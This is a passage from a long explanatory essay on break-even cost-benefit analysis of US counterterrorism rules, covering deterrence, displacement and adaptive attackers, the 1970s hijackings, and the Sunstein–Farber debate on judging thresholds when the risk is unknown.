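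A threshold in attacks averted also makes no sense for a rule that limits damage. For example, a building standard might cost $100 million a year and cut the loss from a bombing from $10 billion to $6 billion. It would avert no attacks, but its benefits would equal its costs if a bombing occurred every 40 years, because each one would do $4 billion less damage. Only six of the 69 rules that OMB counted in 2003 were of this type, and a habit of counting averted attacks might make such rules harder to propose.

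Farrow's longer list of difficulties appears in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a report on restricting chemicals that people can use to make bombs. For example, defences depend on one another, and some are hard to undo. The report's appendix on regulatory assessment describes break-even analysis as a way for agencies to "circumvent" estimating benefits.

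The National Academies also warn that even a well-made threshold has two limits. None of OMB's three methods establishes that a rule would cause the benefit, so an agency has to argue for this separately. The methods also don't consider who pays. For example, a restriction on fertiliser sales has the same threshold whether the cost falls on a few large manufacturers or on thousands of farm shops.

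The experts at the 2011 workshop on border rules were less ambitious than Farrow and Shapiro. They concluded that a full cost-benefit analysis was probably "neither attainable nor desirable" given the uncertainty, and they wanted break-even analyses that describe the conditions under which a rule would be worth its cost. RAND published these conclusions in a 2012 report for the border agency, but the views are the participants', not RAND's.

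The two positions are closer than they sound. As Hammitt told the same workshop, both methods use the same information, so the dispute is largely about whether the agency should write down its own guess at the attack rate. Farrow and Shapiro have the stronger argument about the other unknown, how much the rule would reduce risk. An agency knows far more than the public does about how its rule would work, so it has little excuse for assuming a 100 percent reduction or not stating a figure.

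Several of the workshop's recommendations would help with that. Participants suggested that agencies set out, step by step, how a rule is supposed to reduce attacks, and that the department adopt common standards for collecting expert judgements. DHS staff presented a fault tree, a diagram that breaks one large failure into the smaller failures that would have to happen first. For example, a terrorist can enter the country only if the visa check, the watch list and the border inspection all fail.

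In an invented example, the visa check misses 40 percent of terrorists, the watch list misses half of those, and the inspection misses 60 percent of those who remain. A terrorist's chance of getting in is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12 percent. If better documents reduce the inspection's failure rate from 60 to 45 percent, the chance falls to 9 percent, so a quarter fewer terrorists get in.

An analyst can now compare this with the passport rule's threshold. If terrorists who enter at land borders would cause half of the country's expected losses, a quarter fewer of them would reduce those losses by 12.5 percent. That meets the threshold if a life is valued at $6 million and falls just short at $3 million. If they would cause a tenth of the losses, the reduction is only 2.5 percent, which is below every threshold in the table. The tree still relies on guesswork, but it replaces a question that nobody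 could answer (would the rule cut terrorism by 13 percent?) with several that border officials and intelligence analysts know something about.

The workshop also recommended pilot programmes and phased introduction, so that analysts could compare places with and without a rule. Attacks are so rare that analysts would learn almost nothing about them from these trials. But they could measure how many forged documents inspectors catch with and without the new requirement, which is the figure they need for the fault tree.

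### Working backwards from what agencies already pay

Farrow has since tried to value security directly. In *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), he and Detlof von Winterfeldt examined two projects, one for airport patrols and one for assigning air marshals to international flights. They estimate that both produced large net benefits.

The study's method doesn't need an attack rate because it assumes that the government spends rationally. As a simplified example, suppose an agency pays $100 million a year for patrols, and a new way of scheduling them gives 10 percent more security at the same cost. A rational agency values the patrols at no less than it pays for them, so the extra security is worth around $10 million a year, whether there would be one attack a year or one a century. The study concludes that analysts can value a relative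 improvement in security without knowing the absolute level.

This method works well for comparing two ways to run a programme that will exist anyway, but it can't show that the programme should exist, because it starts from that assumption. The assumption may not hold for the air marshals. If Stewart and Mueller are right that the marshals break even only at several hijacking attempts a year, the country gets much less than $1.2 billion of security from them, and a 10 percent improvement is worth much less than $120 million.

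### Has a high threshold ever stopped a rule?

Break-even thresholds have been published for cockpit barriers, body scanners, border documents and the ammonium nitrate programme, and there is no sign that an agency dropped any of the four because its threshold was too high. The closest case is the ammonium nitrate programme, which was still a proposal when the National Academies wrote about it in 2018, but they do not attribute this to its threshold.

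In most of these cases the agency could not refuse. Congress ordered the border documents in 2004, the ammonium nitrate programme in 2007, and the barriers later. TSA could choose whether to use the scanners, but it had been using them for eight years by the time it published a threshold. A break-even analysis published after the decision can still embarrass those responsible, but it is hard to see how it could have changed the outcome.

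A threshold could be more useful for deciding how strict a rule should be, which Congress often leaves to the agency. OMB's advice in 2023 was to measure the added costs and benefits of each stricter version. Suppose the basic version of a rule is the invented $100 million measure from earlier, which stops half of the attacks and breaks even at one every 50 years. A stricter version costs $160 million and stops 55 percent, and it breaks even at one every 34 years, which looks almost as good. But the extra $60 million buys only 5 more percentage points:

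**$60 million ÷ ($10 billion × 0.05) = 0.12 attacks a year**

The stricter version is worth choosing only if there would be an attack about every eight years. An agency that publishes only the threshold for its preferred version does not show this.

Courts may demand stronger evidence than OMB does that a rule's benefits justify its costs. Graham and Noe describe cases in which federal courts struck down rules because the agency had not shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relation to the costs. In 2023, for example, an appeals court rejected a fisheries rule because its "insignificant benefits" could not justify its financial and privacy costs. They expect courts to go further and to want more than an agency's unsupported assertion that a rule does more good than harm.

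A break-even threshold doesn't by itself show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. If Graham and Noe are right, an agency would take a legal risk today if it published a threshold without saying whether it is met, as TSA did for scanners. But the cases they discuss concern matters such as fishing, finance and wildlife, and judges may well give agencies more leeway on terrorism.

Repealing a security rule is harder to justify than declining to adopt it, because repeal can't recover money already spent. The analysis requirement covers repeals too, as OMB noted in 2023, but the break-even threshold is different. Suppose that $60 million of the basic rule's yearly cost is for equipment that companies have already bought and can't resell. Repeal would save only the other $40 million. The rule was worth adopting if there would otherwise be an attack at least once every 50 years, but it is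 now worth keeping if there would be one at least every 125 years. An official who believes that the true rate is one every 80 years should have opposed adopting the rule but should now keep it.

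## What if attackers are deterred, choose another target or adapt?

The break-even formula multiplies an attack rate by a risk reduction. This approach works well for storms, because a sea wall does not change how many storms arrive or where they strike. But terrorists who see a guard may give up, pick another target, or watch the guard until they find a gap, and each of these responses changes the break-even threshold.

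### Deterrence

Take the invented $100 million measure again. It stops half of the attacks that would beat all the other layers, and it breaks even at one such attack every 50 years. Suppose it also scares off 40 percent of the attackers. Out of 100 attacks, 40 never start, the measure stops 30 of the other 60, and 30 succeed. The risk reduction is now 70 percent:

**$100 million ÷ ($10 billion × 0.70) = 0.014 attacks a year**

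That is one attack every 70 years. Even a measure that deterred one attacker in five and stopped none of the rest would break even at one attack every 20 years.

This calculation needs the attack rate without the measure. Recent experience is a poor guide to that rate because it leaves out the attackers who were deterred. Suppose there would be one attack every 50 years without the measure. If the measure deters 40 percent of attackers, only one attack is attempted every 83 years. An official who compares that figure with the break-even threshold of one every 70 years will cancel a measure that is worth its cost.

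*Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* (Morral and Jackson, 2009) offers a way to compare security systems by how much they deter. This matters, according to RAND, which published the paper, because deterrence may be the most important effect of some programmes.

The primary goal of air marshals is deterrence, but GAO found that TSA had no information on whether they achieve it, and no data on the deterrent effect of any other aviation measure. The layered model doesn't measure deterrence either, because it starts with someone who has already decided to attack. In their 2018 article on bombers, Stewart and Mueller calculate that 18 layers of security would stop 93 percent of attempts by a terrorist organisation that is "undeterred".

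Deterrence could greatly change the marshals' result. With the earlier inputs, they break even if one hijacking every four years would get past every other layer of security. If they also deterred half of those hijackers, they would break even at one every 23 years.

Half is hard to believe, though, because the only deterrence that counts is what marshals add to the other security measures. In the model, a hijacker has a 6.6 percent chance of success without marshals and a 5.9 percent chance with them. Someone who accepts a 93 percent chance of failure is unlikely to be put off by a 94 percent chance. But hijackers may greatly overestimate the number of marshals.

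Mueller and Stewart doubt that security measures deter many terrorists. They argue that anyone dedicated to killing people can easily find another target, so those whom security deters must not have been very dedicated. That may be true, but half-hearted attackers can also kill people, so deterring them is still a benefit.

Their better argument is that if only the new security was holding back a large number of terrorists, there should have been many plots in the months and years after 9/11, before most of that security was in place. There were few. This is good evidence that the security wasn't deterring many amateurs, who need little time to prepare, but weaker evidence about whether it deterred an attack like 9/11, which took years to plan.

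Heavy, visible security does not always deter attackers. Police patrolled the London Underground in large numbers after the bombings of 7 July 2005, but a second team carried bombs into it two weeks later. According to *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* (Mueller 2010), those bombs failed only because they were badly made.

### The hijackers of the 1970s

Deterrence rarely leaves physical evidence, but it may have done so at American airports. According to *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013), airlines began screening suspicious passengers in late 1969 and put up notices about it. Cleaners then started to find guns and knives in the potted plants outside terminals, possibly left by hijackers who had lost their nerve.

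There were 124 hijackings and attempted hijackings of US airliners from 1968 to 1972. In January 1973 the government made airlines search every passenger and carry-on bag, and there were 11 in the next four years. Landes (1977) estimated in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* how many there would have been without the searches. He measured how hijackings up to 1972 had responded to the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences, and projected the result forward. He forecast 41 to 67 additional hijackings if there had been no searches and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level.

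Hijackings might have declined because they went out of fashion. In the 1978 version of his study, Landes tested this by using hijackings outside the United States as a measure of the fashion. He estimated that halving foreign hijackings in the peak years would have been accompanied by 15 to 19 percent fewer American ones, and that raising the chance of capture from 45 to 80 percent would have prevented 55 to 63 percent of American hijackings.

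His figures also allow a cruder check, using foreign hijackings as a comparison. These fell by 60 percent, from about 35 a year in the peak years to 14 a year afterwards. If American hijackings had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 40 from 1973 to 1976. There were 11, which suggests that American measures prevented about 29. That estimate is too low if other countries were tightening their own security at the time. It also overstates the effect of the searches, because it includes any hijackings prevented by the February 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba to extradite or punish hijackers, which cost almost nothing.

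Landes put the extra cost of the searches at $194 million over the four years, excluding passengers' time, and the cost of deterring one hijacking at $3.24 million to $9.25 million. These figures imply that the searches deterred 21 to 60 hijackings, somewhat fewer than he had forecast. He then did a break-even analysis with the loss per passenger as the unknown, and found that the searches repaid their cost if being hijacked was as bad for each passenger as losing $76,718 to $219,221 in the money of the time. If a life is valued at $2 million, for example, that loss equals a 4 to 11 percent chance of being killed. Landes understandably called the costs enormous, since most hijackers until 1972 only wanted to be flown to Cuba.

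The hijackers' motives also limit what his study can show about terrorists. People who wanted to go to Cuba, or to parachute out with a ransom, had something to lose from a search. *Testing a rational choice model*, a later study of hijackings, found that policy changes affected non-terrorist hijackings but found no such effect on terrorist ones.

### Displacement

If a deterred attacker strikes somewhere else, the harm done there offsets some of the harm that the measure prevented. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such shifts in quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modelled how different kinds of attack rise and fall together, and tested whether the pattern changed when governments introduced a new policy. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds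 of hostage-taking rose.

The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift from hijackings to kidnappings and other complicated operations as one for one. If so, metal detectors reduced hijackings but not the total number of terrorist incidents. Sandler told NSF, the US government's science-funding agency, that stronger defences at US embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations of officials and soldiers outside them increased.

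These results conflict with *Testing a rational choice model* on whether metal detectors deterred hijacking. But the two agree that the detectors did not reduce terrorism as a whole by much, if at all, and that finding is more useful for a break-even analysis. Both could still be wrong, because the evidence is thin. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reports an almost complete absence of high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. Enders and Sandler's data also end in 1988, and attackers who want to kill as many people as possible may make different choices from the hostage-takers of the 1970s.

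A one-for-one shift in the number of attacks need not be a one-for-one shift in harm. What matters is how many of the deterred attacks move and how much damage they do at the new target:

**new threshold = old threshold ÷ (1 − share that move × relative damage)**

The relative damage is the average damage a displaced attack does, allowing for its chance of failing, as a fraction of what it would have done at the original target. If 60 percent of deterred attacks move to targets where they do half the damage, 30 percent of the benefit is lost and the threshold rises by about 43 percent. For a $100 million measure that works entirely by deterring half of all attackers, the threshold rises from one attack every 50 years to one every 35.

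| Share of deterred attacks that move | Half the damage | The same damage | One and a half times the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | One every 45 years | One every 40 years | One every 35 years |
| 60 percent | One every 35 years | One every 20 years | One every 5 years |
| 100 percent | One every 25 years | Never breaks even | Never breaks even, and adds to the harm |

The correction applies only to attackers who are free to try again. A bomber arrested at a checkpoint, for example, does not move to another target.

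Displacement therefore weakens the case for protecting ordinary places much more than the case for protecting extraordinary ones. Mueller writes that the United States has about five million commercial buildings, and that a terrorist who finds one guarded can walk to the next. In Israel, suicide bombers who found shopping malls well protected blew themselves up in the street outside. The Israelis claim that fewer people died as a result, but Mueller notes that pavements are often more crowded than the malls.

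He makes the same point about a federal list of some 200 important bridges. The country also has 590,000 highway overpasses, and destroying a busy interchange might do more harm than destroying a listed bridge.

Crashing an airliner into a building is harder to replace with an equally damaging attack. If all the hijackers set off bombs like the one in Boston instead, the loss per attack would fall from $50 billion to $500 million, and the cockpit door would keep 99 percent of its benefit. Even if their attacks were on the scale of the London bombings, the door would keep 90 percent.

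A case from Turkey shows how easily an agency can overstate its success. START (2012), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, says security at the US embassy there deterred an al-Qaeda cell in 2003. That November, bombers linked to al-Qaeda struck two synagogues, the British consulate and a bank in Istanbul, killing more than 50 people. If they were the same cell, the embassy's security saved American lives but may not have reduced the total number of deaths.

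The official definition of a deterrent makes this mistake easier to make. According to *Risk Reduction and Deterrence*, the Department of Homeland Security defines a deterrent as something that "discourages, complicates, or delays" an adversary's action, which covers attacks that move to another target as well as attacks that never happen. An analyst who credits a measure with preventing every attack it deters in this sense will set the break-even threshold too low.

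### How TSA pictured it

TSA's secret scanner study has an appendix on what the agency calls threat-shifting. Its flow chart shows how an attacker responds to learning of a new security measure. He carries on if the measure does not worry him and abandons the plan if it worries him enough. Otherwise he delays, changes the target, brings more resources, or switches to another weapon or tactic.

Two bar charts then show how bombers might respond to scanners. When only some checkpoints have scanners, attackers favour those without. Once every checkpoint has one, attackers turn to other methods, such as a bomb in a checked bag or a rocket-propelled grenade fired from the airport perimeter. TSA labels both charts "notional", so the bars illustrate the idea and are not measured data. The agency warns that the new method could have severe consequences and be poorly defended against.

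TSA left threat-shifting out of its computer model because of the "extreme difficulty" of quantifying it, so it did not affect the study's results. Skilled attackers in the model did, however, look for lanes without scanners. It is odd to assume that they would do this but never put the bomb in checked luggage instead. A bomb in the hold destroys the same aircraft, so the relative damage for this kind of displacement depends almost entirely on how well the airport screens checked luggage.

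In some models, displacement makes security measures more valuable. *The positive force of deterrence* finds that when attackers choose between targets, deterrence can multiply the value of even a mediocre measure by ten or more. The measure has to stop at least a minimum share of attackers, because a target with weaker protection attracts them. A multiplier of ten would make most of the measures in the earlier sections worth their cost, but it comes from a model of how attackers choose, and TSA has no data to check that model.

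### Attackers who learn

An attacker who adapts causes a more basic problem, because the attack rate and the risk reduction are no longer independent. Suppose the $100 million measure is a checkpoint with two shifts of guards. The alert shift stops 90 percent of attackers and the careless shift stops 10 percent. If attackers turn up at random, the checkpoint stops 50 percent of them on average, and the threshold is one attack every 50 years. Attackers who watch the checkpoint for a week will all come during the careless shift. The checkpoint then stops only 10 percent of them, and the threshold is one attack every 10 years. An analyst who tested the guards at random times would still report 50 percent.

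Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue against using fixed probabilities for terrorism at all. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for machines, whose failures are not planned, whereas terrorists research their options before they choose. Even unbiased, well-trained experts working for the defender can give the wrong probability, because the attacker will act on information that the experts don't have.

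A measure can also become less effective over time. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts*, warns that when a defence limits violent groups' capabilities, they change their behaviour to restore them. Suppose a measure lasts 20 years and stops half of all attacks for the first five years, then a tenth once attackers find a way round it. On average it stops 20 percent of attacks, so its break-even threshold is one attack every 20 years instead of one every 50.

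Economists usually model adaptation as a game. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes a game in which the government chooses its defences first and the terrorists choose their attacks in response. Brown and Cox recommend robust decision analysis, which means looking for measures that do tolerably well whatever the attacker decides. TSA suggested a similar "least regrets" strategy of buying technology that works against several kinds of attack.

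Both approaches require the analyst to describe what the attacker knows and wants, which may be as hard as estimating an attack rate. The analyst can more simply publish two break-even thresholds, one for attackers who attack at random and one for attackers who find the weakest point.

Mueller replies that most real plotters are nothing like the opponents in these models. One man who planned to attack a shopping mall in Rockford, Illinois, could not afford the $100 that an FBI informant wanted for weapons, so he traded two used stereo speakers for a fake handgun and four fake grenades. He chose the mall because it was nearby. Mueller also cites the researcher Michael Kenney, who interviewed dozens of officials and intelligence agents and concluded that homegrown Islamist militants plan badly and have little capacity to learn. If such people choose targets more or less at random, treating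 their attacks like storms is a fair approximation.

This is a good answer for the small attacks that make up most of the list. But Mueller accepts that the 9/11 hijackers were patient and flexible, and 9/11 accounts for most of the deaths, so the approximation is worst for the attackers who most affect the result. His reply is also hard to reconcile with his argument about displacement, which assumes that terrorists notice when one target is guarded and move on to a better one. An attacker who picks the nearest mall might well give up if he finds it guarded.

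### Travellers who drive

Security measures also change the behaviour of the people they protect. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (2007), Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon compared US airports that had started screening all checked bags with airports that had not yet started. They found that the screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6 percent overall and 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports. Some of the people who stopped flying drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. They estimated that this caused about 130 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2002.

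That is about as many people as TSA assumes are on board an Airbus A320. If the effect lasted, it would cause roughly 500 deaths a year, and baggage screening would have to prevent about four such bombings a year to save as many lives as were lost on the roads. At TSA's $9.1 million per life, the road deaths would add more than $4.5 billion to the yearly cost. However, nobody can identify the victims, and the estimate depends on how many of the missing passengers drove instead of staying at home. Travellers may also have got used to the new procedures after the first few months.

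Attacks also lead frightened travellers to drive instead of fly. In a separate study, the same economists attributed as many as 2,300 driving deaths after 9/11 to the attacks. An analyst who counts road deaths as a cost of a measure should therefore also count them in the loss per attack. With all 2,300 included, 9/11 killed about 5,300 people, and a measure that caused 500 road deaths a year would have to avert one such attack about every ten years to break even in lives.

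## How can anyone judge whether the threshold is met when the true risk is unknown?

The secondary cockpit barriers break even at one hijacking attempt every 184 years, but nobody knows whether hijackers would try more often than that. To use the threshold, an official must compare it with some belief about the real rate, and the official may have no number for that rate. Two law professors argued in 2014 about how much this matters. Cass Sunstein of Harvard, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, thinks officials often know enough to use a threshold anyway, but Daniel Farber of Berkeley doubts it.

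### Deciding with bounds

*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) gives the example of a company considering an investment in apartments. The company doesn't know what they will rent for, but it knows that the investment pays if the rent is above $800 a month, and that worse apartments nearby rent for $900. It can invest without forecasting the rent, because its lower bound of $900 is above the threshold.

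An official can treat a risk in the same way. The measure passes if the lowest believable attack rate is above the threshold and fails if the highest is below it. The bounds don't help if the threshold falls between them. In another of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $5 billion and is meant to prevent a financial crisis that would cost $1 trillion. It breaks even if it lowers the chance of a crisis by half a percentage point. An economist can still approve it without knowing whether the true effect is 2 points or 10, because both are above the threshold.

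Stewart and Mueller's 2018 article on airline bombers in effect uses an upper bound on the rate of attempts. The last time anyone may have tried to take a bomb into an aircraft cabin in the United States was in 1985, which suggests about one attempt every 30 years. The article instead assumes one every six or seven years, by counting the shoe bomber and the underwear bomber, who both boarded abroad. Even at that rate, each dollar spent on air marshals to stop bombers yields only about two cents of benefit. A lower rate would reduce the benefit further, so the marshals fail the break-even test even though the true rate is unknown. But a measure that passes at the assumed rate might fail at the true one.

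A long quiet period can also supply an upper bound on the true rate, as the 25 years without a successful hijacking do in the case against the marshals. But it can't supply a lower bound, because it is always consistent with a rate of zero. To approve the barriers, an official needs some other reason to think hijackers would try at least once every 184 years. The 9/11 attacks are one reason, though a single event is weak evidence of how often such events happen.

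When there are no bounds, Sunstein suggests comparing the benefit with something that agencies have already priced. For example, the value of a statistical life can serve as a ceiling for the value of preventing many injuries. If that also fails, the agency should state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost, so that others can challenge them and check them later. He concedes that if an agency in this position says the benefits justify the costs, it is "opting for precaution," relying on a hunch or merely stating its conclusion. He says the same of rules against terrorism when nobody can say how much they would reduce the risk.

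One of his own illustrations shows how easily this happens. A security agency wants scanners that cost $900 million. It argues that because one attack can cost far more, the scanners are worthwhile even if they have a very small probability of averting one. If the $900 million is a yearly cost, a very small probability is not enough. The scanners would have to avert two attacks every three years if each attack cost $1.3 billion, the loss TSA used for an Airbus A320, or one every 29 years if each cost $26 billion, Stewart and Mueller's figure.

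### Are bounds any easier to find than estimates?

Farber (2014) points out in *Breaking Bad?* that agencies turn to break-even analysis only when they are too uncertain to make an estimate. He thinks it may be too optimistic to expect the same agencies to produce reliable upper and lower bounds. An upper bound in particular requires knowing about rare disasters, which agencies have a poor record of imagining. His examples include terrorists using airliners as weapons, a massive blowout at a deep-water oil rig and a tsunami that causes a nuclear meltdown.

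This is a strong objection to upper bounds on the largest attacks, but it doesn't apply to every bound. People can often be sure that a stranger is between 30 and 60 without being able to guess their exact age. An analyst can also choose a bound that is deliberately too generous, as Stewart and Mueller did for bombers. But generous bounds are far apart, so the threshold is more likely to fall between them.

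Farber also expects officials to set the bounds on a risk too low. Members of a close-knit group tend to talk each other into extreme views and ignore contrary evidence, which psychologists call groupthink. The problem gets worse where people who warn of risks lose promotions, as seems to have happened before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. People are also optimistic by nature and give too little weight to losses that are years away. An agency that approves similar projects for years without an accident comes to regard the danger as negligible. Those years are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, since a disaster that happens once a century on average has a 78 percent chance of not happening in any given 25 years.

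Since 2001, the pressure on counterterrorism officials has probably been to set the upper bound too high. Mueller and Stewart describe the "Threat Matrix", a spreadsheet that gave senior officials thousands of leads every day. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, wrote that believing even half of it could drive a person crazy. An official who reads that list every day is unlikely to set the upper bound too low. Farber's psychological argument applies much better to dangers that nobody is watching, such as a hijacked airliner used as a missile in the summer of 2001, than to the years after an attack.

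The answer also depends on the wording of the question. Sunstein describes how the Department of Justice calculated a break-even value per visit for a rule on wheelchair access to toilets. One part of the rule had an unmet cost of $32.6 million a year and would affect 677 million visits, so it broke even if users valued their safety, independence and dignity at 5 cents a visit. Another part broke even at $2.20 a visit. Sunstein objects that a per-visit figure makes costs look trivial, because at $2 a visit an employee who goes twice a day, 300 days a year, would account for $1,200 a year.

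Farber similarly notes in Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) that people asked whether to spend $5 million to save a thousand sea otters may answer differently from people asked whether ten million citizens should each give 50 cents. The extra $75 billion a year for homeland security could likewise be presented as 300 Boston bombings a year or as about 65 cents per American per day. An official should probably see a threshold in more than one form before deciding.

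### A harm that is probably small

Farber's best argument concerns what he calls tail risks, which are unlikely outcomes that would do enormous damage. Suppose officials think there is a 95 percent chance that a threat does $10 million of harm a year and a 5 percent chance that it does $10 billion. The average is:

**0.95 × $10 million + 0.05 × $10 billion = $509.5 million a year**

A measure that costs $100 million a year and removes all of the harm is worth about five times its cost on average, because there is a 5% chance that the harm is very large. But officials who ask whether the harm is likely to exceed $100 million will reject the measure, since there is a 95% chance that the harm is only $10 million. They will also reject it if they leave the unlikely case out of their upper bound on the harm.

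The break-even formula isn't to blame for this, because it works with averages. The officials have compared the threshold with the most likely harm instead of the average harm. One remedy is to treat the chance of the bad case as the unknown. Each percentage point of that chance adds about $100 million to the average, so:

**break-even chance of the bad case = ($100 million − $10 million) ÷ ($10 billion − $10 million) = 0.9 percent**

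The officials now know what they have to judge, but they may still be unable to judge it. Few people can intuitively grasp the difference between a 0.5 percent chance and a 2 percent chance, and here that difference determines whether the risk meets the threshold.

They also have to ask whether the measure would work in the bad case. If it prevents the $10 million of ordinary harm but none of the $10 billion, its average benefit is only $9.5 million a year, which falls far short of the threshold.

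### When the proposal passes too easily

A measure can also pass the test while a better one goes unexamined. In 2012 the Department of Justice issued standards to prevent rape in US prisons. It valued preventing one rape of an adult at $310,000 based on a public survey, or $480,000 based on legal compensation, and put the total harm from prison rape and sexual abuse at about $52 billion a year. The standards cost around $470 million a year, so they had to prevent about 1 percent of that harm to break even.

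Sunstein broadly approves of this analysis, though he says the department should have explained why it expected to achieve the 1 percent. Farber focuses on the department's refusal to make the standards stricter, which several commenters had urged because the proposed standards passed so easily. The department refused partly because states might not fully carry out more expensive standards. Farber replies that a state that ignores a standard doesn't get the benefit but doesn't pay the cost either, so this is no reason to think stricter standards would be worse value for money.

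A threshold for one version of a rule does not indicate whether a stricter version would be better. Sunstein mentions stricter and looser versions of the prison rule but sets them aside. Farber objects that break-even analysis encourages agencies to consider only whether to adopt the proposal in front of them, when under a presidential order they are supposed to choose the option with the largest net benefit.

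### Methods that require more information

Farber recommends that agencies consider several other methods before settling for break-even analysis. The first is expert elicitation, a careful survey in which experts from inside and outside the agency estimate how likely different levels of harm are. Including outsiders makes groupthink less likely. The method requires experts who know something about the question and a way to combine their answers. Suppose half of them put the chance of the $10 billion case at 0.1 percent and the other half put it at 10 percent. The average is about 5 percent, which none of them believes. The measure passes at that average, even though half the experts would reject it.

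Expert elicitation complements break-even analysis by supplying the estimate of the risk that an official needs to compare with the threshold. Farber's other methods replace that comparison.

One rule is for decision-makers who have several theories of a threat and no idea which is right. They work out the average result of each option under the most favourable theory and under the least favourable one, then choose the option with the best weighted average of the two. They don't need to assign a probability to either theory, but they must choose a weight that expresses how pessimistic they are. If one theory implies $10 million of harm a year and the other implies $10 billion, the $100 million measure passes if the worse theory gets a weight of at least 0.9 percent.

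This weight equals the break-even probability, although it now describes an attitude. It also depends heavily on the worst case. If a lobbyist persuades officials that the worst theory implies $100 billion a year, a weight of 0.09 percent is enough. Farber acknowledges in a footnote that the method might encourage interest groups to exaggerate, but says they probably have reason to do so already.

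He suggests thinking of this weighting as a way to limit regret. For example, if nobody ever tries to hijack an airliner again, the $13.5 million spent on the barriers each year is wasted. If hijackers would make one attempt every 50 years, going without the barriers costs an average of $50 million a year in extra losses, which is the worse mistake. For air marshals, the yearly figures are $1.2 billion wasted and $6.6 million in extra losses. An official who can't choose between the two theories can therefore buy the barriers and drop the marshals.

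A third method, the Klibanoff-Marinacci-Mukerji model, accounts for how much a decision-maker dislikes not knowing which theory is right. The decision-maker gives each theory a probability, works out the average loss under each, and combines these losses with a formula that gives extra weight to large ones. If the formula squares each loss before averaging and then takes the square root, and the probabilities are 95 and 5 percent, the threat in the example counts as a loss of $2.2 billion a year instead of $510 million. The decision-maker would pay up to $2.2 billion a year to remove it.

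The model therefore requires a probability for every theory and a measure of how much the decision-maker dislikes uncertainty. Break-even analysis requires neither until the final judgement. Farber concedes that decision-makers may be unable to supply the probabilities when uncertainty is deep, so the model is hardest to use in the same cases as break-even analysis.

He also mentions rules that limit risk, such as keeping the chance of a particular disaster below a set level. Cost then matters only in choosing the cheapest way to stay under the limit. Somebody has to choose the limit, and an official who doesn't know the chance of an attack can't tell whether a measure keeps it below that limit.

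Agencies could also describe the possible outcomes in words and leave the choice to politicians. The law behind the prison standards calls for "a zero-tolerance standard" on prison rape, which Farber reads as an instruction to resolve doubts in favour of protection. He worries that break-even analysis makes political choices look like calculations. But voters can see from a published threshold what a politician would have to believe to support a measure, which they may not be able to see from a description in words.

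Farber notes that Sunstein offers no experiments or follow-up studies showing that officials decide better with break-even analysis than without it. That is fair, but Farber gives no such evidence for his alternatives either, and he calls his own conclusion tentative. In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, Revesz (2014) welcomes break-even analysis as long as it doesn't divert attention and money from measuring benefits properly. More elaborate methods also have drawbacks because, as Farber wrote in 2022, extra analysis takes up staff time and delays rules that might do a lot of good.

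### Should officials pay extra to avoid the worst?

The measure against the tail risk passed the break-even test on average losses alone. A risk-averse official will pay more than the average loss to avoid a chance of disaster, much as householders pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back.

In *Aviation Security, Risk Assessment, and Risk Aversion for Public Decisionmaking* (2013), Stewart and Mueller tested how much risk aversion could strengthen the case for air marshals. They used utility theory, which can give large losses more weight than their money value, and simulated the uncertain inputs. They found that an official who goes by averages should install the barriers and do without marshals at every attack rate. The very risk-averse official mentioned earlier, who is 48 percent likely to keep the marshals, assumes a 1 percent chance of an attack each year. Stewart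 and Mueller estimate that the marshals break even at 2.4 attacks a year, which is 240 times that rate, so the official's risk aversion has to make up the difference.

Stewart, Ellingwood and Mueller (2011), in *Homeland security*, worked backwards to infer how risk-averse a government must be to spend $75 billion a year on preventing terrorism. Mueller and Stewart say that even the agencies that regulate nuclear power and pollution are far less cautious.

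*Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* argues that officials should be roughly neutral towards risk because money spent out of fear could save more lives elsewhere. It accepts that fear of terrorism is understandable in ordinary people, but says that people die when officials let fear overwhelm their analysis. The argument is persuasive if the savings would go to something better, which a security official can rarely guarantee. It is also stronger for a $50 billion attack, which the US government can absorb, than for a $5 trillion nuclear explosion.

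Stewart and Mueller allow for some risk aversion in their 2018 article. They borrow a principle from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, that a safety measure is required unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The regulator commonly accepts costs of up to three times the benefits, and sometimes up to ten times. Stewart and Mueller use a factor of three for terrorism, which divides every break-even attack rate by three.

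The factor of three changes the verdict on some measures. Bomb-sniffing dogs return 44 cents of benefit per dollar at the assumed rate of one bombing attempt every six or seven years. Going by averages, they fail because they would need about one attempt every three years to break even. With the factor of three, one every nine years is enough, so they pass. The police and FBI, who return 69 cents per dollar, also need this allowance to pass. Air marshals would need a factor of about 40.

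Officials can also allow for fear by putting a higher value on each death. Mueller later used a doubled value of a life from *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010). Robinson and colleagues start from an average of about $6.5 million, based largely on risks at work. People may dread terrorism more than an accident at work, know less about how likely it is, and have less control over whether they face it. Robinson and colleagues conclude that these differences could raise the value, possibly doubling it.

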